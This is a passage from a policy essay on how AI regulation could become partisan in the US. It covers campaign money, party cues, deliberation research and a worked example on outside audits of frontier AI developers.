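Competition with China can also unite or divide the parties, depending on the policy question. Leaders of both parties support limits on chip exports when the issue is military technology, but most Democrats and most Republicans disagreed in the May 2026 Fox News poll about whether America should coordinate with other countries on AI. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire tries to use the agreement on exports to make progress on domestic regulation. He argues that if the United States kept its chips, models and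 chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands, its lead would be large enough to let it regulate AI at home without falling behind. This argument should appeal to people who oppose regulation mainly because of China, but it gives those who simply distrust regulators no reason to change their minds.

The committee that handles a bill and the lobbyists who work on it are useful clues to the policy area the bill has entered. The lobbyists are especially useful clues if they were already opposing each other before AI became an issue.

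### When a president takes a position

The state cases involved little pressure from the White House, and Jacobson and colleagues do not treat a president's position as a separate trigger, though it probably should be one. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), Frances Lee compared Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties divided more often over subjects on the president's agenda. A president's success helps his party and hurts the other, even when nobody has a strong view of the policy itself.

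Early in 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit. The Trump administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word "safety" had not previously been associated with either party, but officials who kept using it could now seem to be disagreeing with the president.

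Trump has since moved in both directions on particular measures, and Republicans have not always followed him. David Sacks and Ron Johnson opposed public stakes in AI companies around the time Trump was praising the idea. In Florida, the Republican governor-elect Byron Donalds supported state AI rules even though the White House was trying to stop states from making them. Politicians who answer to a state's voters have reasons to disagree with a president of their own party.

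The order of events can help show whether a president's position is causing a division. If a legislator supported a bill in committee but voted against it after the president condemned it, the president's influence is a likely explanation. If the legislator had opposed similar bills for years, the president may only have shared that position. Experiments in which researchers name a policy's sponsor can distinguish these explanations more clearly, but they measure voters' reactions, not legislators'.

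### Campaign money

Two groups of political committees spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and wants a single national framework with light rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started a few months later to support stricter regulation. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit, on the condition that the group did not use it for elections.

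The Leading the Future network does not belong to a party. One arm, American Mission, supports Republicans, and another, Think Big, supports Democrats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that a Republican strategist and a former Democratic aide run the network together. Industries that want influence whichever party wins usually take this approach.

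The two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent the most on a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's law on AI developers. The networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries nationwide. NDTV Profit gives slightly higher figures, with $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

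Bores had almost twice as much outside AI money on his side as against him, so the result does not show that the industry can buy a seat. It is also poor evidence of a conflict between the parties, because the race was a Democratic primary. The fight may have affected later donations, however. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In October Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the named donors to Leading the Future's super PAC, said he would not give again. That left the network, which had set out to support both parties, with less support among Democrats.

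Both groups then largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculated from federal records that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. This makes their results hard to interpret. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, but many held safe seats and would have won anyway. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

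Curi found that most of the two groups' television and digital advertisements did not mention AI, so voters could not have learned from those advertisements which party to associate with AI regulation. The groups influenced politicians more directly, by showing them what might happen to a candidate who wrote an AI law. But that influence had limits. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, and he later publicly supported state rules that its donors oppose.

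Other campaigns did put AI in their advertisements. A group called Guardrails Alliance gave voters a reason to compare individual candidates by attacking both Republicans and Democrats over their positions on AI. It spent more than $1 million each against the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez and the Republican candidate Aaron Flint. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, encouraged voters to think of AI as a reason to vote against a party by attacking only Republicans' records on it, in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

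Industry leaders' personal donations have probably done more than either network to connect AI with one party. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans. Musk gave far more, spending about $224 million on Texas alone. Democrats in turn made these donors a target. After the election, Greg Casar promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would be printing.

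Some of this would have happened without AI. Musk's money would have made him a Democratic target even if he had owned only a car company. But if voters come to see AI rules as a way to punish Republican donors, Republican legislators will find those rules harder to support, even where their own voters want more regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects the pressure to regulate to be stronger, because members of Congress fear angry voters more than the industry's money. A legislator under both pressures might vote for a rule on data centres but against the rest of a Democratic bill.

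Knowing where each donor's money goes and what the advertisements are about helps show whether money is dividing the parties, but the donors may be hard to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sledge, according to which Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to a request for comment.

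### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People sometimes deny that a problem exists because they dislike what others want to do about it. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this on climate change, air pollution and crime. Three of the experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each (Duke University, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 2014).

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation thought temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market remedy. Democrats' belief in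 the forecast did not depend on which remedy they read about.

Both versions gave the same forecast, so the evidence about temperature cannot explain the 33-point difference. But if about 30 Republicans read each version, the margin of error would be roughly 23 points, and the true difference could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Some Republicans may also have been protesting the tax when they answered, rather than expressing real doubt about the forecast.

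Liberals can react in the same way. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happened when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

Solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the proposed solution, could affect both parties' views of frontier AI. If a security researcher warned that a new model can find flaws in hospital computers and called for federal licensing of developers, a Republican who dislikes licensing might decide that the danger is exaggerated. A Democrat who distrusts Trump's Defense Department might decide the same if the researcher instead proposed that the Pentagon take charge of the model.

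In the October 2026 ABC News poll, Republicans and Democrats shared fears about hacking and jobs but not about economic inequality. This fits this explanation, because people usually associate inequality with taxes and redistribution, which Republicans tend to oppose. It doesn't prove the explanation, because Republicans may instead believe that AI will benefit most people, or they may care less about inequality whatever its cause. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the climate experiment with an AI risk, describing the same danger to everyone and changing only the remedy.

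In conversation, the clearest sign of solution aversion is that someone accepts that a model is dangerous until a particular rule comes up, and then begins to question the danger. The rule may well be what they object to, though they are not necessarily being dishonest. Solution aversion can look much like reasonable scepticism, since it makes sense to want stronger evidence before accepting an expensive remedy. But a careful sceptic would ask for better evidence before acting, without becoming more confident that the danger is imaginary.

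### What happened with climate change

Republicans and Democrats used to disagree less about climate change. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, as Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap reported in *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011). The gap grew from 11 points to 41, and two-thirds of the increase came from Republicans becoming more doubtful.

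Politicians also moved apart. In 2008 John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, campaigned for a limit on greenhouse gas emissions with permits that companies could trade. A year later the policy was part of President Obama's agenda, and only eight Republicans voted for a Democratic bill with a similar system, which the House passed by 219 to 212.

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) emphasises Republican voters' apparent reaction against Democratic leaders as a cause of their climate scepticism. A common explanation is that conservative politicians and media taught these voters to doubt climate science. Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to record whose messages appeared in news coverage. Scepticism rose and fell with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats.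 To test whether the messages could be a cause, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through a website that offers small paid tasks.

According to an article from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, conservative news outlets had a mixed record on climate science, and Republicans mostly heard about the danger of climate change from politicians they already opposed. If that is right, a cause can lose Republican voters without any Republican leader campaigning against it.

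We cannot fully separate this backlash from solution aversion in the historical record, because Democrats tend to talk most about climate change when they are promoting a climate bill. A Republican who became sceptical might have disliked the speaker, the cost of the bill, or both. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) gives further reason to think that political messages mattered. Conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical about global warming, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. If conservatives merely distrusted scientists, following the news should have had a similar effect on their views of both subjects.

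The comparison is a warning for people who want stricter AI rules. With Democrats in control of Congress, many of the best-known advocates of regulation will be Democrats. Republican voters may become less supportive just because they hear the case mostly from the other party. Verasight found lower Republican support for public ownership when it named Bernie Sanders as the sponsor, which is what a small backlash of this kind would look like.

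But frontier AI differs from climate change in several ways that could slow polarisation. Many Republican voters already believe AI poses risks. About six in ten wanted stricter regulation in October 2026, and NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of all voters in the exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Republican voters have also heard warnings from their own side, including from Bannon and Hawley. And while fossil fuel companies had a common interest in selling fuel, the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on opposing sides of the debate over how strictly the government should regulate it.

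Republicans and Democrats can disagree about how to reduce the dangers of AI without either side denying them, because the choice of remedies is wider than it was for climate change. Most proposals to limit emissions raised the price of energy or restricted its use, which many conservatives disliked. A Republican who takes the dangers of AI seriously can support chip export controls, lawsuits against developers or a stronger role for the military, while a Democrat who shares that concern can support a licensing agency.

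These differences may not last. AI is changing faster than the climate debate did, and a single event could make it a firmly partisan issue, such as a serious accident that one side blames on the president. Pollsters could detect a backlash if they keep asking Republicans the same questions through 2027, while Democrats in Congress hold hearings and bring bills to a vote. If Republican support fell for all AI rules, that would resemble what happened with climate change. If it fell only for the measures Democrats had campaigned on, Republicans could still propose rules of their own.

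## Keeping a discussion on specific actions

A moderator cannot stop a president from taking sides on AI or a donor from buying advertisements, but she can choose the order in which an audience hears things. In many political discussions, people learn who is behind a proposal long before they learn what it would do. A moderator, journalist, pollster or legislator can reverse that order in five steps:

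1. State the action.
2. State the harm it should prevent or the benefit it should bring.
3. Hear the best case for it and the best case against it.
4. Ask what evidence would change each side's mind.
5. Say who supports it and who opposes it.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly on subjects other than AI, and their results support some steps much better than others.

### How the steps work

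Suppose a public meeting is discussing a hypothetical bill in Congress. The bill would require companies that train the largest AI models to tell the Commerce Department within three days if one of their models enters another organisation's computers without permission. A company that failed to report would pay a fine of up to 1% of its yearly revenue, and the law would expire after five years.

Reading out that description completes the first step, because it answers the five questions that identify a government action. Without it, people can argue when they don't disagree, because they are picturing different bills. To check, the moderator can ask two people what a company would have to do the morning after a break-in, and the step has failed if their answers differ.

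The description should include who would run the scheme, even though the names of its supporters come last. Someone may reasonably trust a commission with members from both parties more than a single official whom the president can dismiss, and that is a judgement about the action itself. The audience usually learns much less about what a bill would do from knowing who sponsored it.

The invented bill is meant to let other developers, hospitals and banks fix a security flaw before another model or a criminal uses it. People can judge a rule only if they know its purpose. The step has failed if the stated purpose, like "making AI safe", would fit almost any measure.

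A moderator could ask how serious the audience thinks the problem is before describing the bill, because hearing the proposed remedy first may affect their answer. In the climate experiment on solution aversion, Republicans were more likely to doubt a temperature forecast after reading about a remedy based on regulation. But a discussion that begins with the dangers of AI may never get as far as a bill.

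In the third step, the moderator should ask people who hold each view to present it. Supporters of the bill would say that a company has little reason to publicise an embarrassing break-in, so other possible victims may hear of it too late. Opponents would say that three days is too short to find out what happened, that a leaked report could help attackers, and that a company which must report every break-in has a reason not to look for them. This step matters because many people have heard only their own side's arguments. It has failed if someone who opposes the bill hears the case against it and says those aren't their reasons for opposing it.

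The fourth step separates disagreements that facts could settle from those they could not. A supporter might give up on the bill if the department received reports for two years and never warned anyone. An opponent might accept it if a hospital lost patient records through a flaw that a developer had known about for a week. Some people will answer that nothing would change their minds. That can be an honest answer if they object on principle, and the moderator should then stop asking them for data. It is a clearer sign of failure when someone names the evidence he wants, gets it, and then asks for something else.

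The moderator names a policy's supporters last because party cues can change people's opinions of it even when its content stays the same. In the Verasight experiment, Republican support for public ownership of AI companies was 11 points lower when the question named Bernie Sanders. The names are still worth giving because they help people guess how a law would work in practice and who might profit from it. Some people may then reasonably change their minds about whether officials would enforce the bill fairly, but those who also change their minds about how often AI models break into computers are probably following a party.

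A moderator has more control than most people over whether a discussion starts with what a proposal would do or with who sponsored it. A journalist writing about the Sanders bill has to name its sponsor, but can use the headline to say that the bill would make AI companies hand over half of their shares and name the senator in the first paragraph. A pollster can name the sponsor to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compare the two groups. A legislator who chairs a hearing can ask every witness the same opening question, such as what their organization's members would do differently the day after the bill became law.

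### The Maryland surveys

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (PPC) has tested something close to the first three steps on AI policy. From 30 July to 7 August 2025, it surveyed 1,202 adults about proposals then before Congress. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before giving their view. Experts from both sides of the debate had checked that the briefings were balanced and that the arguments were the strongest available.

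*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey whose main proposals concerned AI programs that make decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending and health care. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against regulating these programs convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them. At least 38% of respondents must therefore have supported the test despite being convinced by the least persuasive opposing argument (59% plus 79%, minus 100%).

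This is good evidence that support for the test did not depend on people having heard only one side. PPC's 2026 surveys are larger but show less about the effect of arguments, because respondents only said whether they favoured or opposed each proposal. In February 2026 PPC asked about 2,000 of the 2,509 adults in a national survey the AI questions. The table compares the proposals that appeared in both years.

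| Proposal | Republicans, 2025, after arguments | Republicans, 2026, without arguments | Democrats, 2025, after arguments | Democrats, 2026, without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test for new decision-making programs | 84% | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 82% | 73% | 78% | 77% |
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 89% | 81% | 88% |
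| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 85% | 78% | 83% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without human command | 75% | 81% | 77% | 82% |

Republican support for the five proposals averaged 81% in both years, and Democratic support averaged 79% in 2025 and 82% in 2026. Hearing arguments therefore seems to have made little difference overall. But different people answered several months apart and PPC changed some of the wording, so the comparison is not an experiment. For example, the 2025 version of the audit proposal also required companies to fix any problems.

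PPC asked about two broader proposals in 2026. It found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations, and that 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported a treaty to regulate "large-scale AI programs". If about 850 people from each party answered, the margin of error for these gaps was nearly 6 points, so the true gaps could have been close to zero.

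In May and June the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) repeated the questions with 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that majorities of both parties supported every AI proposal in every state and district. Republican support for the new agency ranged from 66% to 85%. A Republican candidate in a close race could therefore have supported such an agency, at least as PPC described it, without opposing most of the party's voters.

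By October the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) had found 106 policies on AI and other subjects that majorities of both parties supported nationally. That total is a poor measure of how often the parties agree, because PPC deliberately chose questions that had won support from both parties in its earlier surveys, according to its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026).

The format may also make agreement look stronger than it is. Respondents had no "unsure" option, and they came from online panels that people choose to join. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans favoured a new tax on fortunes above $50 million (Program for Public Consultation, *National Common Ground Surveys*, 2026). Republican voters may differ that much from their party's leaders on taxes, or some may have agreed to a reasonable-sounding proposal that they would drop after hearing the case against it.

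But the survey did find partisan disagreement on other questions. Most Republicans favoured opening protected wildlife lands to oil and gas production, and most Democrats opposed it. The parties also had opposite majorities on whether presidents should be able to remove the independence of federal agencies without congressional approval, with 54% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats in favour. The AI question did not specify whether the proposed agency would be independent of the president. Including that detail might have made support much less even between the parties, so PPC's description would not have passed the first step of the procedure.

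The surveys also do not measure how people would choose between alternatives. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently of other countries on AI, yet 78% of Republicans in the PPC survey favoured an international treaty. Many Republicans may prefer independence in general but still accept a particular treaty. They may also have favoured the treaty because PPC did not offer independence as an alternative.

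The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) emphasises the agreement between Democrats and Republicans, but independents were consistently less enthusiastic, with 63% favouring the treaty on large-scale AI and 67% favouring the test for new programs. Some independents may have known less about AI. In PPC's questionnaire (2025), 53% of them had read or heard at least some news about it, compared with over 70% of people in each party. These differences are a reason to report independents' answers separately instead of treating agreement between the parties as agreement among everyone.

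### America in One Room

PPC's respondents read arguments alone at a screen. In September 2019, researchers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for "America in One Room", a long weekend of discussion. It was a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues with balanced information, and answers the questionnaire again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Trained moderators hid their own views and made sure each group covered the arguments on both sides. The groups also agreed on questions for panels of experts with differing views. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire.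 Nobody had to announce a final opinion, and there was no show of hands. A control group of 844 people answered the questionnaire at about the same times without taking part in the discussions.

The researchers classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end, and most members of each party who had an opinion were on the same side as their party's strongest partisans. By the end, the parties had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and on 19 the change was statistically significant, according to Stanford News (2021). Opinions in the control group barely changed.

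On all five polarised immigration proposals, Republicans moved towards the Democratic position, but on four of them Democrats moved further away from where Republicans had started. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The gap between the parties' average ratings still narrowed, from 3.75 points to 2.33, because Republicans moved more than Democrats did.

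Fishkin and his co-authors argue that people who have heard only one side are likely to change their views when they seriously consider the other. Perhaps Republicans had heard fewer of the opposing arguments on immigration. Bias in the event seems a less likely explanation, because experts with opposing views had vetted the materials, and more than 90% of Republican participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Democrats also changed their minds on some subjects. For instance, their average support for requiring zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses fell from 6.9 to 6.1. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy, the gap between the parties did not narrow.

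The results support the third step of the procedure and fit the advice to keep people's allegiances out of the discussion until the end. But the researchers did not test the two separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is discouraging for journalists, who can give readers both sides of an argument but can't bring them together with strangers to discuss it.

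The effects may not last either. According to PolicyEd (2022), an education site, participants were more likely to moderate their views in the short run but eventually returned to their old ones, though they did become more active in civic life. This may be enough for a moderator who wants a group to reach a careful decision that weekend, but it will not be enough for someone trying to prevent years of polarisation.

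The parties also have not yet taken firm opposite sides on most AI proposals, whereas they had on the ones discussed in Dallas. The experiment shows that discussion can reduce an existing division, but not that it can prevent one, which is what people worried about AI becoming a party issue mostly want.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* provided a closer test in October 2025. It brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's 2024 AI law. Separate control groups had 273 and 67 people. The law covers software that makes decisions about jobs, housing and health care, so even this event provides little evidence about frontier models. Its samples are also so small that it could detect only fairly large differences between the parties.

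### Explaining how a policy works

An easier method would be to ask people to explain how a policy works. Many of us think we understand a zip or a toilet until we try to explain how it works. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that the same is true of policies, and that people become less extreme when they notice the gaps in their knowledge.

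The researchers first asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and sanctions on Iran. Each participant then explained in detail how two of the policies would work. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. The researchers also measured how far people's opinions were from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. Among the 87 who had given their opinions at the start, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. This small change is equivalent to about one person in eight moving one point closer to neutral.

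In a second experiment with 112 people, some explained how a policy worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Opinions became more moderate only among those who gave explanations. The difference between the two groups was at the edge of statistical significance, so it might not have been significant if a few people had answered differently. In a third experiment, each of 92 people could keep 20 cents, turn it down or give it to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

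These results do not seem reliable, so a moderator may not be able to calm an argument about AI licensing simply by asking everyone how the licensing office would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They published their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. None of the main effects was statistically significant. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions were just as extreme as before.

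The replications were about three to four times the size of the originals, so they deserve more weight. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, also lists a second failed replication, published in 2023 by Walker and colleagues. Explanation might still moderate opinions under other conditions, such as a face-to-face conversation, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it.

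Asking for explanations is still useful in the first step of the procedure. A legislator who can't say who would receive an incident report, or what the recipient would do with it, has found a gap in her bill. If she becomes less confident that she understands the bill, she may look for the missing facts, even if she supports it just as strongly.

Crawford and Ruscio did confirm an older finding that people who justify their existing beliefs come to hold them more strongly. If the moderator asks each person in turn to defend their own position in the third step, the discussion may therefore leave everyone more certain than before. It would probably be better to have one speaker present each case and then ask the audience which opposing argument they found hardest to answer.

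### Advice on keeping AI out of party politics

Some people who want stronger AI rules have tried to win support from both parties. In May 2026, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden, published an essay in The New York Times called "This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I." According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they wrote that they "disagree on plenty" but that the security risks of AI deserve a careful response from both parties. They asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of frontier models.

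Their essay follows the first step of the procedure by naming specific actions, but it reverses the last step, since readers see the authors' names before anything else. The names are part of the argument here, because a Republican and a Democrat can each find one they may trust, which gives both a party cue to support the proposals. Support based on those names could disappear if either party's leaders came out against the proposals. House leaders of both parties later backed limits on chip exports, but there is no sign that the essay caused this.

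*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should not share opinions on unrelated subjects, such as immigration or the Middle East, because doing so puts off people who might otherwise have listened. It gives the example of an astronomer who has found an asteroid that may hit the Earth and who also posts constantly about housing policy. Her views on housing may be right, but people would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real. The essay accepts that AI safety is itself political, because advocates want laws, treaties and limits on powerful companies.

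The essay recommends that AI safety organisations take no position on other issues, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that advocates look for champions in both parties. It attributes the division over climate change partly to activists who took up too many causes. The essay offers no direct evidence for this, though it may be partly true. The research on climate opinion described earlier gives more weight to what party leaders said than to what activists posted. Researchers could test the advice by showing people the same argument for an AI rule from a speaker whose online profile mentions either only AI or AI and several divisive causes.

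Staying silent on other issues also conflicts somewhat with having champions in both parties. Conservatives may listen to Steve Bannon or Josh Hawley on AI partly because they agree with them on other issues, so a Republican senator who spoke only about AI would probably be less persuasive. The advice to stay silent makes more sense for a research institute, which needs both parties to believe its test results, than for an elected official.

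One commenter on the essay rejected its aim altogether, arguing that AI safety advocates had avoided the left for too long and that some had joined AI companies which then raced one another. The commenter said the left already distrusted those companies and would be a better ally than the right, which mostly wanted industry and military power. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI does not work, and so disagrees with the safety movement's most basic claim. The author also pointed to Republicans who are worried about AI, including Hawley and Ron DeSantis, and said the party would hold power until at least 2028. The midterms have since divided power between the parties, so advocates still need allies in both.

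### When separate powers add up

People who oppose government power in general may object to the whole procedure. One of them might oppose the invented reporting bill because it is one more federal power over AI. Her general view contains useful information about how governments behave, even if she may seem to be avoiding the details. Congress passed the 2022 chips law to subsidise factories, but officials later used some of its money to buy shares in Intel. Someone who had judged the law only as a set of grants would have missed one of its most important effects.

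In the third step, a moderator can partly address this objection by asking how a future official could use the new power in ways its sponsors do not intend. If the opponent fears that the Commerce Department will use incident reports to block new models, the bill could forbid that use. An expiry date would also force Congress to vote again on the power. Someone might accept five powers one at a time but reject them as a package, so legislators should sometimes review all the powers the government already has over AI companies.

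These answers do not fully meet the objection. Congress can remove a safeguard as easily as it added one, and few people in 2022 would have thought to warn about a government shareholding in Intel. General distrust of government protects people against abuses that nobody has thought of yet. On the other side, someone who believes governments usually act too late may likewise have good reason to support a clumsy rule now. The moderator should accept both as real reasons and not treat either speaker as having misunderstood the bill.

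### Agreement on weak rules

Legislators can often reach agreement by removing whatever the other side dislikes, but the resulting law may do very little. Idaho's law on bail software passed unanimously after its sponsor dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased. In Colorado, a group of business representatives and others worked for months on changes to the state's AI law and unanimously backed a new version in 2026, as TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reported. The group had discussed both its goals and the risks of particular wording, much as the first two steps recommend. The state then replaced its law with a weaker one.

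The second step helps show when this has happened. If the invented reporting bill is meant to warn other possible victims, a compromise that gives companies 90 days to report largely defeats that purpose. A journalist can say so even if many legislators from both parties voted for it. Voters in both parties also agree on some strict rules. Large majorities of each told PPC that some AI programs should have to pass a government test before anyone uses them.

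But legislators and lobbyists, not voters, write bills, and a well-run discussion gives them no reason to accept a strict rule they dislike. It also cannot show whether a weak law is better than none. Officials might learn from a weak reporting rule and later strengthen it, or Congress might decide that it has dealt with AI and move on. Both are plausible, so people who agree completely about the danger of AI may still disagree about whether to accept a weak law.

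### When one party takes up the issue

Some advocates might prefer one party to own AI as an issue. Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rivals to handle it. That party then has a reason to spend its limited time in Congress on the issue, while an issue no party owns may always seem less urgent than something else. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, a major health insurance law, in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and it is still in force. If they had waited for Republican support, they might have passed nothing.

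In an NBC News poll from March 2026, 57% of registered voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite, The Washington Times reported. The voters polled did not trust either party to handle AI, so a party that won their trust could gain a lot of votes.

For the next two years, however, ownership alone will not produce a law. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that end debate. They will then need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. They could avoid the 60-vote rule with a budget bill, but a reporting or licensing requirement would probably not qualify, because such bills must deal mainly with taxes and spending. Laws that pass with one party's votes can also be fragile. Democrats passed large tax credits for clean energy without Republican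 support in 2022, and Republicans cut many of them three years later.

A party can also own an issue and still be specific about what it would do. If Democrats campaigned on AI in 2028, they could tell voters which companies would need a licence and who would issue it, and a moderator could take their plan through the same five steps as any other. The procedure does not require the two parties to agree or to seek agreement.

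This answer is less convincing over a longer period. A party that campaigns hard on AI for two years might win enough seats in 2028 to pass a stricter law than any compromise available now. But the campaign might also lead Republicans to oppose every AI rule for a decade. The choice between compromising now and campaigning depends partly on how soon someone expects the most dangerous models, since a person who expects them in 2027 cannot wait for the 2028 election.

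## A worked example: outside audits of frontier AI developers

Suppose two people, Ruth and Carl, open a public debate on government control of AI with speeches that will sound familiar. Ruth, who is in favour, says, "A few rich men are building something that could kill thousands of people, and nobody checks their work. Their promises mean nothing. The government has to take control of AI while it still can."

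Carl opposes outside audits. "Washington wants to run another industry it doesn't understand," he says. "It will bury small companies in paperwork, leave their secrets for China to steal, and tell the machines what to say. Keep the government's hands off AI."

Neither of them has mentioned a law. A moderator could instead ask them both about requiring frontier developers to let an outside body audit their safety practices. Several versions of that requirement already exist, and they differ a good deal.

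### The versions on offer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promised to monitor its own models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

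Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315 on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require outside audits. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

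The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It sets out two kinds of audit. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly check that it follows its own published safety plan. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and the company's precautions are good enough.

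| Text | Who audits | What the auditor checks | How often | What follows a failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Whether safety controls work as intended | No fixed schedule | A board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Signed, with auditors due by the end of the year |
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party with no financial interest in the company | Whether the company follows its own safety plan | Yearly, from January 2028 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Law, taking effect in January 2027 |
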